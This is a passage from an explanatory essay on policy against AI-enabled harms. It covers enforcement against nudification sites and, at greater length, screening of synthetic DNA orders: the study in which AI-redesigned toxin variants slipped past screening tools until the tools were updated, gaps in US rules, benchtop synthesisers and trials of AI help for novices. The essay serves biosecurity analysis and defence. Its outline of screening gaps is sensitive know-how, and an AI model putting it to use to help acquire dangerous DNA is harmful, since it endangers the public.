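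Laws are harder to enforce against foreign sites, and fines do not deter operators whom authorities cannot find. Shultz and colleagues observe that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, whereas most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. The only site that disappeared in December was subject to the law of a member state, which fits this pattern, although one case proves little.

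Even so, these sites rely on companies that regulators can reach. Mantzarlis found that they used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps out of their stores, search results and services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further. They would require search engines to drop every result from a seized domain, and require hosts, payment companies and domain registrars to check their customers.

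Many people, including schoolchildren, use nudification tools because an app store or search engine leads them to one and the first picture is free. Cutting off those routes could reduce the number of offenders, and it would work the same way whichever model the sites used. It would not stop people who share adapters on specialist forums, and a determined user could still find a site through a private link or run a modified model at home.

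## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laws against sexual deepfakes apply only after someone has made an image. Governments must stop a biological attack before it happens, because a single one could kill a vast number of people. Biological attacks are therefore the hardest case for relying on social and legal frameworks instead of restricting models.

Defences in other fields improve partly through failure. Companies repair software after break-ins, and others learn from the flaw that harmed one of them. A society might not get a second chance with an engineered pandemic, and its remedies would be slow to arrive. Even with exceptionally fast development, the first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials reached the British public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If infections doubled every two weeks and nothing slowed them, one case would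 become about 17 million in about eleven months (24 doublings). Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune, but the arithmetic helps explain why Amodei doubts that defenders could keep up with attackers in biology.

The best defences therefore work before an attack. AI models can supply only information and designs, so an attacker may still need physical materials such as synthetic DNA, which others can control.

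### What a DNA order reveals

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, and their order determines which proteins a cell makes. Laboratories send the sequence they want to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Almost all orders are for ordinary purposes such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the Washington think tank IFP, calls DNA orders the most promising place to intervene, because they identify both the buyer and the sequence requested.

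Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated research makes sense. This check is essential because, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out, legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens.

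Screening software does well on known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the makers of several screening tools a set of test sequences without the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern.

Even a good screening tool leaves staff many orders to check. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of which is malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to examine about 1,000 innocent orders to find the malicious one. The assumption that malicious orders are rare is realistic. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.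 With so few attempts, nobody can judge screening by the number of attackers it has caught.

### How researchers found and repaired a flaw

AI can also design proteins that differ from those in the databases. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to redesign one toxin on a computer and tested the new sequences against four DNA companies' screening. Nearly all of them passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

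Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available programs to design roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the matching DNA sequences through the companies' screening tools without making any of the proteins. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. The developers then updated their tools.

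| Test | Share of variants flagged |
|---|---|
| One tool, before the updates | About 23% |
| Average across tools, after the updates | 72% |
| The same average, counting only variants more likely to work | 97% |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the last from a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They can't be compared directly as before and after, because the 23% describes one weak tool and the others are averages. The 97% matters most, because a variant that doesn't work is no threat, but it depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. In a later laboratory study using harmless proteins as stand-ins, researchers found signs that the design programs they tested may not yet be good enough to produce variants that both work and get past the updated tools.

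The repair took ten months. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains that the team followed a practice from computer security and kept the flaw secret until companies had widely adopted the fix. This risked someone else finding the flaw first, and the design programs were public throughout. Researchers who want the sensitive data must still apply to a non-profit organisation, which checks their identity and purpose.

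The team could not have recalled the design programs, so it strengthened a defence that works whichever program an attacker uses and however they have modified it. The fix was also easier to deliver than most software patches, because only a few developers had to update their tools and the laboratories that buy DNA had nothing to install. But it didn't address DNA companies that don't screen orders.

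In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated tools still worked well against widely used design programs. They expect the tools to become less effective as design programs improve. They want new tools that predict what a sequence does instead of measuring how closely it resembles a known threat, but no such tool is ready for use.

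### Who has to screen

American companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this to 2002, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The government later issued guidance, but companies were free to ignore it.

In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page on the rules, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. But the government relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements that they did.

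President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework in May 2025. They missed his deadline by 15 months and issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, sets out the main changes:

- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has verified.
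- They must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
- Researchers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy is mandatory only for buyers with federal money and for suppliers that want to sell to them. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), NIST's work also depends on available funding, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says it is uncertain whether the money will arrive.

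Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the American market. Neither has passed, and both will lapse unless Congress acts before its current term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

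### How much of the market is covered

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen both orders and customers. The consortium, an industry group, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the number of companies outside the consortium may matter more than their share of capacity. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

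Cost keeps some companies from screening. By one estimate, the customer check costs £0.95 for a gene-length order, which is small compared with the harm it might prevent. But the company pays for a check that benefits the public, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. A law requiring every company to screen would remove that advantage, which helps explain why large American DNA makers support one.

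*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* proposes another approach, a free automated screening service that keeps customers' orders confidential. Governments that fear putting their own companies at a disadvantage would have less reason to hesitate to require screening, though someone would still have to pay staff to investigate flagged orders.

### What benchtop synthesisers change

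A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the buyer no longer has to send each sequence to a company that could check it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires each machine to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

This is a restriction built into a product that the user controls, much like the trained refusals in an open-weight model. It should be more durable than those refusals, since people can't copy a machine for free or download an altered one. But the policy covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange but do not have to. Like published weights, older machines will be around for years, but the machines need supplies and eventually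 wear out.

### How much AI helps novices

The number of people who could misuse synthetic DNA depends on how many have the skill to work with it. If AI gives novices that skill, screening will have to stop more people.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on those needed to work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

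The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered participants slightly or helped them substantially.

AI helps much more with written and computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 the hard part for a novice was carrying out the lab work. A written answer cannot easily convey how to handle delicate samples or notice that something has gone wrong.

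That may already have changed. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and a novice can now show a model photographs of a failed experiment and ask what to try next. The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about today's models. It also did not cover people with some training, who might need help with only one or two steps. Because the harm would be so severe, it would be unwise to design defences that assume novices will keep failing.

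### Screening compared with restricting models

Screening has three advantages over withholding a model or filtering its training data. Like other social defences, it works whichever model an attacker uses. Companies can update it after a flaw appears, and vaccine researchers can still order what they need once a supplier has checked them.

Screening's weakness is that it covers only one way of obtaining dangerous DNA. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, and Endy worries more about secret government weapons programmes, which can make their own DNA. Screening also does little to stop someone from learning and planning, and it has to work when the order arrives.

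Restrictions on models act earlier than screening and affect different people. Filtering mainly hinders novices, whereas screening can also stop an expert who needs to buy DNA. Suppose filtering would stop half of would-be attackers and screening would stop 90% of those who remain. Out of 100 would-be attackers, ten would get past screening alone and five would get past both.

The calculation assumes that filtering and screening fail independently. A capable group might be able to get around both, in which case adding filtering would help less. But finding an unfiltered model does not give someone a convincing employer and research project to show a DNA company. Once a comparable unfiltered model is available, only screening still offers protection.

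This is why many experts want both. IFP favours delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities while governments build defences. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants protections inside protein design programs as well as better screening, though developers of open programs would find those protections hard to preserve. Screening also has unusually broad support in the AI industry. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a law requiring screening. A month later, Microsoft and Anthropic took opposite sides in the dispute over open weights. A screening law would cost AI companies almost nothing, so their support doesn't show that they would accept restrictions on their own models.

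Securing DNA synthesis has received little investment for its importance. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work on it full-time. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would limit the damage if an attacker got past every earlier defence, and would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.
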